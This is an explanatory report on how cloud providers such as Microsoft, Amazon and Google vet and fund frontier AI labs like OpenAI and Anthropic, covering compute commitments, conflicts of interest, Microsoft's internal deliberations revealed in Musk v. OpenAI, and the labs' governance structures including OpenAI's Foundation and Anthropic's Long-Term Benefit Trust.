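# How large investors and cloud partners vet frontier AI labs, and how their terms affect the labs' governance

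## The investors, the labs and what each side gets

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both rely on much larger companies for money and computing capacity. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic since 2023, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia later pledged money to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity, and each also develops its own AI models.

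Due diligence is the investigation an investor makes of a company before committing money. Someone buying a small stake in a start-up usually wants to know whether the technology works, whether the accounts are sound, who controls the company and what legal risks it faces. Cloud providers have reason to ask the same questions, but they are strategic investors, meaning they also have a commercial stake in the company, for example as a supplier, distributor or competitor. A provider that expects to sell the lab billions of dollars' worth of computing may therefore have good reason to make a deal that looks poor as an investment. Its commercial position can also count against a deal, since even a financially attractive one may strengthen a rival.

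### Why labs need money and computing capacity

Training a model requires running specialised chips on large quantities of data. Every answer the model then gives customers takes more chip time, so a lab's costs grow with the number of customers as well as with the size of its next model.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in revenue and spent $9.86 billion, about 58% of that revenue, on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) bases these figures on the company's amended S-1, the registration document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Revenue had grown by about 47% since the previous quarter, and spending on compute and infrastructure by about 77%.

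By then Anthropic had signed for $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of that in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can pay this from the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. That reserve is about four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, so most of it must have come from investors and lenders. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has fixed obligations to its suppliers, while its own customers can leave at any time.

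Money alone does not guarantee a lab the chips it needs. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, covers three of these partnerships. It notes that customers could not buy the AI chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design, and could only rent them through those companies' clouds. Other chips were also in short supply. In a post accompanying the report, the FTC quoted an employee of one cloud provider who complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share and had begun to hoard. One company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the time, and that partnering with a cloud provider was an important way to stay ahead.

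### Why the companies that sell capacity also invest

The cloud provider gains a very large customer. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, put revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the financial year to June 2026, counting both cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, with $6 billion still unpaid.

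A lab needs outside funding to buy on this scale. When its cloud provider is the investor, the lab spends part of the investment on the provider's own services, which FTC staff call circular spending. They suggested that this may also be a way for the provider to limit its potential losses.

A cloud company's shares in a lab can matter as much to it as its sales. Microsoft valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in an October 2025 announcement, reproduced by McKenna, who writes on accounting and audit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment". In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, primarily from its investments in Anthropic, while its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), earned $16.6 billion in operating income.

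The effect on reported profit is uneven, and comparisons between investors have to allow for their accounting methods. Microsoft uses the equity method, which means it books its share of OpenAI's profit or loss. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and increased it by $0.2 billion in the same quarter a year later.

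Cloud providers also learn where demand is going. In a document the FTC quoted, one provider described the information from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Providers get models to sell as well. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that over 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, which offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

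### The legal form of the lab and of the money

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor therefore buys into a company whose directors may lawfully turn down the most profitable course. An investor in Anthropic may also have no vote on the matter, because some of the company's shares are non-voting, and strategic partners are the main holders of those shares.

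Amazon began with a different instrument, the convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. An investor that lends $1 billion with the right to convert at $10 a share can claim 100 million shares, worth $3 billion if the price reaches $30. If the lab does badly, the investor is still a creditor. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026.

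Notes can also make a lab's accounts hard to read. When the lab's value rises, the shares it owes noteholders gain value, and under fair-value accounting the lab records the increase as a loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. It attributed $72.4 billion of the loss to revaluing convertible notes, derivatives and simple agreements for future equity (contracts that promise an investor shares at a later date). Everything else accounted for about $8.3 billion, roughly a tenth of the net loss.

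### The main partnerships in December 2026

The table lists separately what investors have paid, what they have promised, and what the lab has promised to spend. One source is Rijo (2026), who went through the contracts that Anthropic published with its S-1 in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Another source is the website invest24, which reposted the announcement in which Microsoft and Nvidia pledged money to Anthropic. Where a cell is marked "unconfirmed", a reviewer should take the sum from the companies' own filings before relying on the row.

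| Partnership | Investor has paid | Investor has also promised | Lab has promised to spend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $11.9 billion by June 2026 | $1.1 billion, the rest of a $13 billion commitment | $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, announced October 2025 | CentrumXP; Microsoft |
| Amazon–OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; OpenAI free to work with AWS since April 2026 | CentrumXP |
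| Amazon–Anthropic | $18 billion by 30 June 2026 | $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | EconoTimes; Sean |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion in press reports up to 2024, including a pledge of up to $2 billion; later payments unconfirmed | $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets; option on up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price, agreed March 2026 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | FTC; Rijo; EconoTimes; Sean |
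| Microsoft–Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | invest24; Sean |
| Nvidia–Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Up to $10 billion | Unconfirmed | invest24 |

Google's two promises may overlap, because any shares it buys under the option reduce the funding left under a linked agreement. Adding them together could overstate how much money Anthropic can expect from Google.

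The $13.75 billion that FTC staff list as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, in their table of publicly reported investments, includes money Microsoft had promised but not yet paid. The staff took $13 billion of it from a Microsoft filing for the quarter to September 2024, and the sentence they quote describes "total funding commitments". Eighteen months later Microsoft had paid in $11.8 billion, according to a later filing cited in om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

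The labs have also promised to spend far more with their cloud providers than those providers have promised to invest in them. Amazon's payments and remaining commitment to Anthropic come to $33 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on AWS. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is about a twentieth of the $250 billion OpenAI has agreed to spend with Microsoft. Circular spending can therefore explain only part of these contracts. The labs will have to get the rest from customers or other investors, and a cloud provider that counts on the full amount is relying on them to do so.

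### One partner in four roles

A cloud provider can own part of a lab, sell it computing, resell its models to other businesses, and offer rival models. The FTC left open what advantages the providers might gain from their "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". Supplying the computing is a fourth role, and each pair of roles creates a different conflict.

Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it. If it charges OpenAI a dollar more for computing, it collects the whole dollar as supplier and bears roughly 27 cents of the cost as shareholder, leaving aside tax and the rest of the contract. The stake reduces Microsoft's incentive to overcharge but does not remove it. Being a supplier can also distort an investor's judgement, since a cloud provider may fund a weak lab to book the lab's spending as sales.

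A shareholder benefits when a lab sells its models through every channel, but a distributor would rather be the only seller. Nadella counted Azure's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models among the benefits of the October 2025 agreement. The April 2026 change then made it possible for OpenAI to work with AWS.

A shareholder that competes with the lab may see finances, customer numbers and development methods that its own model teams could use. One provider wrote in an internal document that through its partner "we can more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" AI models. Such a shareholder also profits when the lab does well, so it may compete less hard. Microsoft has a financial interest in two competing labs, having pledged money to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

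Scarce chips create a conflict of interest for a cloud provider that both supplies a lab and competes with it, because the provider has to divide capacity between its own models and the lab's. The FTC raised the possibility that a provider might limit computing for its partner as well as for other developers. If the provider also distributes the lab's model, it could respond to a shortage by favouring customers who buy the model through its own store over those who buy from the lab directly.

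Distributors that compete with a lab can steer buyers towards their own models. Anthropic has a lot at stake because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' account of the filing.

Most of this is inferred from incentives. The FTC staff described access to computing and sensitive information as areas to watch, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

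### What the evidence can support

Investors seldom publish their due diligence files, so outsiders have to rely mainly on a regulator's study, a lawsuit and a stock-market filing. None of the three was meant to assess how well an investor checked a lab.

The FTC conducted its study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written answers from companies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency asked for the agreements and for documents explaining the strategy behind them. It also asked about their practical effects, including on governance rights, product releases and the topics of regular meetings. Other questions covered competition, inputs such as computing, and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies supplied material up to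 September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025.

To protect trade secrets, FTC staff combined or anonymised the confidential findings and blacked out parts of the quotations. The study may therefore show that a provider held a consultation right without identifying the provider, and staff warned that a given term might not apply to all three partnerships. The study's age is a bigger limitation. Amazon's figure has grown from $8 billion in the FTC's table to $18 billion, and the labs signed every dated spending commitment in the table above after the companies had stopped supplying documents. The study is good evidence of the kinds of terms in the early deals but weak evidence of who holds which rights now. The FTC's summary of its orders also doesn't mention due diligence reports by name, although the papers it requested on strategic rationale come close.

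The 2026 trial of Musk v. OpenAI, brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, supplies much of what the FTC removed, in internal messages and sworn testimony that include names and dates. But the litigants chose the exhibits to help them win, so an embarrassing email is more likely to appear than the dull memo that puts it in context. Microsoft may have written a diligence report even if none appears among the exhibits. The case also concerns OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to how Amazon or Google examined Anthropic.

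Anthropic's filings are the most recent of the three and the most exact about money. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it in November. Its 33 exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic produced the filings to sell shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for their accuracy. They record the terms the parties agreed to rather than the vetting that came before.

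Large parts of the contracts are also redacted. US rules let a company omit details that it treats as private or confidential, provided they are not material. Rijo found that Anthropic had withheld chip prices, several of the prices at which investors can convert into shares, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's funding and the revenue targets tied to Google's. Outsiders can therefore see that Google may make $30 billion depend on Anthropic's revenue, but not how hard the targets are to meet.

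## Checking the technology and the business case

The exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI show in unusual detail how Microsoft decided whether to back OpenAI. Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with discounted computing since 2016. In August 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked for far more, and Microsoft turned him down. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late (The American Lawyer, *Litigators of the Week*, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether Microsoft had vetted OpenAI well.

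### Is the research good?

In 2017, after OpenAI's software had beaten a professional one-on-one at the video game Dota 2, Altman wanted to move on to teams of five, which he thought would take about $300 million of computing at list prices. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he also thought nobody at Microsoft or among its partners was pushing AI as hard. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes that message and one from Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research. Shum had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was also sceptical.

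They may well have been right about AGI. But OpenAI could be valuable long before anyone built AGI if its researchers knew how to use more computing power to build better models. Microsoft could not tell much about that from a visit made a year earlier.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, Scott (2019) called it a mistake to have dismissed the labs' game-playing work. He had changed his mind after his own engineers struggled to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Training it took them about six months because Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't up to the task. Google had already had the model for at least six months, and similar models had raised its search engine's score by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott put Microsoft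 "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

This is good evidence that Microsoft trailed Google but weaker evidence for choosing OpenAI, because the model Microsoft had so much trouble with was Google's. Redactions cover much of the email, so Scott may have made the case for OpenAI in the missing parts. GeekWire reported that Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches.

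An investor can run Scott's test on the lab itself by having its own engineers reproduce one of the lab's results and recording how long they take. It can also try unreleased models on tasks the lab hasn't seen, and ask for results from a series of training runs of increasing size, including the failures. Getting this access before signing is difficult. FTC staff found that partnerships gave cloud providers access to model specifications and development methods, but a lab has good reason to withhold such information from a competitor that may still decide not to invest. The investor may then have to rely on demonstrations the lab has picked.

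### Will the work help the investor's products?

By January 2018 Nadella was complaining that Microsoft rented hardware to OpenAI cheaply and learned nothing in return. Scott wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the graphics chips used for training). Altman had offered to share technology with Xbox in exchange for more support. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that the Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the extra $35–50 million in Azure credits.

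Asking a product team to pay from its own budget is a useful check, since a team can express enthusiasm without spending anything. But the team can only value uses it already has in mind. For example, Xbox might have put a price on better computer opponents, but it had little reason to do so for a general language model.

In a June 2019 memo reported by GeekWire, Scott and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told the board that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. This reason for investing did not depend on any one product. Google already had this kind of workload. The investment also gave Microsoft a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Within six months the companies had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3.

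In the FTC's study, the provider that spoke of a "crystal ball" similarly expected the partnership to make its chips, networks and data centres more competitive. One participant estimated that joint design had improved the chips' performance for the price.

Cloud providers disagreed, or changed their minds, about whether a partner could replace their own research. One saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own model was competitive. Executives at a provider, possibly the same one, agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI. A provider that plans to develop its own model needs the right to learn the lab's methods, while one that gives up its own research needs much stronger evidence that the lab will survive and keep supplying it.

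Sales figures are the most direct evidence of demand, and at least one provider in the FTC study saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. But revenue targets can change how a lab operates. In 2022 Altman told OpenAI's staff that Microsoft needed to see $100 million in revenue to justify its next investment, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice-president there. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team in response, GeekWire reported. Higher revenue after such a request is not independent proof of demand, because it is partly a result of the investor's request.

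### What will it cost?

Under the 2016 contract, OpenAI paid $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million. Microsoft projected a $15 million loss over three years, which implies it expected to spend about $25 million providing the service. OpenAI was on course to use up the allowance in half that time.

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, worked out that Altman's new request would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, which he called "a non-starter". He would have accepted a deal that broke even, or a loss small enough to count as marketing. To justify this deal, he wanted more than $500 million in additional revenue that Microsoft could not earn more efficiently some other way, according to Warren (2026), in *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure*.

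The old contract would have been a poor basis for estimating the new cost. At the old contract's ratio of cost to list price, $300 million of computing would have cost Microsoft about $125 million. Even if OpenAI had paid nothing, Microsoft would have lost less than Zander estimated. Newer hardware may explain the difference. Musk had told Nadella in June 2017 that the project needed 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips.

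An investor should ask the lab how much it actually used under earlier contracts and what training runs it plans next, then estimate what the hardware for those runs will cost. List prices are of little help because they overstate the value of what the provider is giving away.

Even an accurate estimate of the loss can lead to the wrong decision. Zander compared the loss with the revenue the deal would directly bring in, and left out what Microsoft's engineers might learn from serving OpenAI. Two years later, that potential learning became a central argument for investing.

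### What can the investor recover if the lab fails?

OpenAI warned early investors that they could lose their entire investment. Its 2018 term sheet advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Microsoft was better placed than most to take that risk, because some of its $1 billion might come back through OpenAI's spending with Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) pointed out.

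A provider can also keep the technology and the data centres if a lab fails. Nadella said in 2023 that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. In another document in the FTC study, someone at one of the cloud providers expected the company to recover its capital spending even if the lab ran out of money, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally in the "improbable case of default".

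This weakens the incentive to investigate. Suppose a provider builds $10 billion of data centres for a lab with a 20% chance of failing, and a thorough review would lead to changes that cut that chance to 10%. If the data centres would be worthless without the lab, the review saves $1 billion in expected losses. If the provider could recover 90% of their cost, the saving falls to $100 million. That may still pay for a technical review, but the provider has much less reason to look for problems that would mainly harm the lab's other shareholders or the public.

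The recovery estimate also depends on why the lab fails. If its managers make bad decisions while demand for AI stays high, other developers will want the chips. If customers stop paying for AI, every provider may have spare capacity at once, and the chips will be older by then. A reviewer should ask what the capacity would fetch in a weak market and how much work adapting it for another customer would take.

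One provider said publicly that the team deciding on its investment was separate from the one negotiating the lab's cloud commitment. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investment and the commitment as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Separate teams can miss a shared risk because the investment team may count on cloud sales to limit its loss, while the cloud team assumes that the investors have checked whether the lab can pay.

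### What if a rival invests instead?

Microsoft had worried about Amazon from the start. When OpenAI launched in December 2015 with AWS among its donors, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. Microsoft won OpenAI's account the following year.

In January 2018, Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS, disparage Azure and then share a major innovation with Microsoft's competitor. Scott also worried about bad publicity, but doubted that OpenAI's goodwill alone was worth the price. According to GeekWire, OpenAI had already taken the Dota 2 project to Google.

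Zander thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce nothing unique that gave its cloud partner an advantage. That is nearly impossible to establish for any good research group, and a company that applied the rule consistently would have to fund most of them. It makes more sense to estimate how likely the rival is to get exclusive rights, how much damage that would do, and for how long. The best evidence is a written offer from the rival, but confidentiality may prevent the lab from showing one, and the lab has an interest in exaggerating how much the rival wants a deal.

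Exclusive rights also keep rivals out only temporarily. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI came with exclusive cloud rights, but by April 2026, nearly seven years later, OpenAI was free to sell through AWS. In July the Financial Times reported that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

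Some providers may accept less than exclusivity. At least one provider in the FTC study wanted to make sure a major developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

Gates thought Microsoft should build its own AI. According to Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment*, Nadella recalled in an interview that Gates had told him he would "burn this billion dollars". The objection had some force, because an in-house programme would have left Microsoft in control of the research and not dependent on a small outside lab.

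Scott told the board that gaps in experience and talent would make such a programme "time-consuming and risky". His BERT-large example supports the claim that it would take time, though Microsoft did eventually train the model. The board approved the investment, and Nadella recalled that it was not very hard to persuade people that the field was important and the bet risky.

OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns, but Hood noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so hardly constraining. GeekWire reported that she expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure revenue than from its capped return if OpenAI succeeded. Her argument therefore depended on OpenAI remaining a large Azure customer.

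Microsoft was offered a different deal in 2019 than in 2017, so correcting an earlier misjudgment does not fully explain its change of position on OpenAI. Altman first asked for a discount on a gaming project. By 2019 Microsoft could buy a share of the profits, a licence and exclusive cloud rights, and OpenAI was working on language models. Scott, who in March 2018 had wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, also saw Microsoft's weaknesses more clearly by then.

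It is harder to establish how thoroughly Microsoft examined OpenAI. Scott testified that after he discussed the new structure with Altman in 2018, Microsoft still had substantial technical, financial, legal and governance diligence to do. The emails and the board memo mostly record the arguments of executives who wanted the deal, so they cannot replace the reviewers' findings.

### The larger bet of 2022 and 2023

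Gates's concern about dependence resurfaced as the sums grew. In April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft later dominated the software business.

Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without. A calculation like Zander's does not include this loss. An investor can roughly gauge it by asking its own researchers what they would do with the same chips, though their answer will also be biased because they are competing for the capacity. Nadella responded to the risk by securing access to OpenAI's intellectual property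 and continuing to build expertise inside Microsoft.

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting that a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI would return $92 billion, about seven times as much. A footnote added a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a target.

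The $92 billion figure may have been a ceiling, since the FTC noted reports that OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were capped at that amount. If so, the board also needed to know how likely Microsoft was to receive it. If OpenAI would pay either the full amount or nothing, Microsoft needed about a 14% chance of success to break even, before accounting for the years it would have to wait. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

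The $13 billion was only a small part of Microsoft's spending on OpenAI. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including the investment, Azure infrastructure and hosting, would be "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. GeekWire reported that the news site The Information put revenue at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, counting server rentals, sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and revenue-sharing payments.

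The investment itself was at most about 13% of the total spending, so a review of only the stake's price would have missed most of the money Microsoft was committing. Subtracting either revenue figure from the spending would not give Microsoft's loss, because the periods differ and the data centres will last for years and can serve other customers.

### What Amazon and Google have disclosed about Anthropic

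The FTC study quotes providers anonymously, so the one that planned to resell capacity could be Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The study therefore has no equivalent of Zander's estimate for either Anthropic deal. It also does not show what Amazon's or Google's engineers thought of Anthropic's models, or whether a senior figure objected as Gates did.

Amazon gave some of its reasons publicly in October 2023, when it announced that Anthropic would train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and help develop later versions of them. That would give Amazon a demanding customer for its chips, much as Scott wanted one for Azure. The announcement does not show how much weight Amazon gave this, or what it checked first.

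Anthropic's early cloud commitments give a rough idea of how much of their investments Amazon and Google could expect to recover. According to press reports collected by FTC staff, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's second $4 billion investment. It committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had reportedly agreed to invest. Google would still have had to pay for chips and electricity, so if it kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales, the $3 billion would return $900 million, or about a third of its investment.

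## Checking who controls the lab and what its mission binds it to

In late 2018, Microsoft still had to review OpenAI's governance as part of its diligence. Governance matters more at a frontier lab than at most start-ups because an investor can own a quarter of the lab and still be unable to replace its directors, who may have a duty to put something else ahead of profit.

### Reading the founding documents

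A reviewer starts with the charter, the founding document that a corporation files with the state. The charter is rarely enough, because shareholders may have agreed separately on how to vote, and a trust or nonprofit that holds a controlling share has its own rules. Five questions cover most of what an investor needs to find out.

| Question | Where to look | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
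| Who elects and removes the directors? | Charter, voting agreements, trust agreement | Empty seats, and the right to refill a seat after investors remove someone |
| To whom do the directors owe duties? | The charter's purpose clause, state law | Subjects on which directors must disregard shareholders |
| Who can change the mission? | Amendment clauses, letters from regulators | A veto whose holder someone else can replace |
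| Who can enforce the mission? | State law, trust agreement, undertakings to regulators | Minimum shareholdings for bringing a lawsuit |
| What has the lab told investors about profit? | Term sheets, the prospectus | Warnings that look like boilerplate |

The amendment clauses are worth reading first, because they set out how the other terms can be changed. Share classes with the same name can have very different voting rights. At OpenAI, a single Class N share gives its holder a majority of the votes in elections for directors, while Anthropic's Class N shares, which its cloud partners hold, carry almost no voting rights.

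Some of the documents are private. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, does not require a limited liability company to file its operating agreement, which sets out who controls it. OpenAI did not file the one for its 2019 company. Anthropic's trust and voting agreements were also not public in early October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). An investor offering a billion dollars can insist on seeing such documents before it signs.

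### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose directors elected and removed one another. In 2019, so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, the directors moved the business and its staff into a for-profit company and kept control of it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" because they can override investors who had no part in choosing them. The paper concludes that OpenAI's directors apparently had no duty except to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefited all of humanity. It also reports that Microsoft came to own 49% of the company but still had no vote on the directors.

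Microsoft had some contractual protection. Wetter acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, at a time when it had supplied 98% of the for-profit entity's capital. He added that it had never refused a request. Approval rights let an investor stop a sale or merger, but they are little help if the board delays a product or dismisses the chief executive.

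The company capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in. With a cap of ten times, for example, an investor who put in $1 billion could collect up to $10 billion, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In the same warning that advised investors to think of their money as a donation, OpenAI told them that its duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Any careful reviewer would have seen this, but would have found it much harder to work out when the board would invoke that duty or whether investors would hear about it beforehand.

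OpenAI also changed the mission's wording in its 2019 restructuring, dropping a reference to being "unconstrained by the need to generate financial return". Investors presumably welcomed the change, but a board that can loosen its mission without asking them may be able to tighten it the same way. A reviewer should therefore treat the wording at signing as provisional unless someone outside the board has to approve amendments.

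### What the attorneys general required in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with no profit cap. The nonprofit would have become a large shareholder without control of the company. At least one investor had made new funding conditional on ending the cap.

But OpenAI's nonprofit could not give up control without approval from the two officials who oversee it, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still removed the cap on investors' returns.

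Under the structure the two offices accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Holders of two-thirds of the shares the Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation can fill the empty seats at once. Microsoft then owned 27% of the company, or about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft could block a removal alone, but it would need the support of holders of roughly another 30% of those outside shares to remove a director.

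The Foundation can also veto certain major transactions and changes to the company's public purpose, so it is fairly clear that investors cannot amend the mission without its consent, however many shares they buy.

OpenAI's directors balance shareholders' interests, other people's interests and the mission when they decide ordinary business matters, but on safety and security they "must solely consider the Mission", and the charter shields them from liability for doing so. The attorneys general treat every action and decision by members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as a safety and security issue, so investors would struggle to argue that the committee was deciding a business matter. The committee can stop a model's release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

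An investor who thinks the directors have struck the wrong balance in an ordinary business decision is unlikely to win in court. Delaware law protects the decision if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Fried and Reiter point out that if a company's shares are not listed, only shareholders with at least 2% of it can sue to enforce the balance. At the value Microsoft put on its stake in October 2025, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $10 billion. Most of the people the mission is meant to benefit therefore have no way to enforce it.

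The attorneys general are a stronger check. They expect the Foundation to use its power over appointments to further the mission, and Fried and Reiter think they could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who worked against the mission. They also required a majority of independent directors on the company's board. However, all except one of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. The committee's chair must sit only on the Foundation's board, so at least one committee member has no duty to the company's shareholders.

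### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic did not start as a nonprofit, so no attorney general has the kind of authority over it that those of Delaware and California have over OpenAI. It set up a separate trust instead. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's aim as giving directors the accountability and incentives to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Their power comes from a special share, Class T, which has no claim on profits.

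*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. One of those four seats requires an additional approval, and a reviewer should find out who gives it.

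The trust has the right to elect four directors, but in early October 2026 one of its seats had been empty since May, loops reported. Its appointees then held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. During those months the trust could not count on outvoting the rest of the board, although it could have changed this by filling the seat.

The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth place was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust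 looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given the four trustees' careers. That may reassure an investor who worries that the trust will block profitable products, but anyone relying on the trust to recognise a dangerous model should be less comfortable.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the S-1, that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees object, they have to work through the directors they elected. The trust therefore cannot halt a release directly, as OpenAI's committee can.

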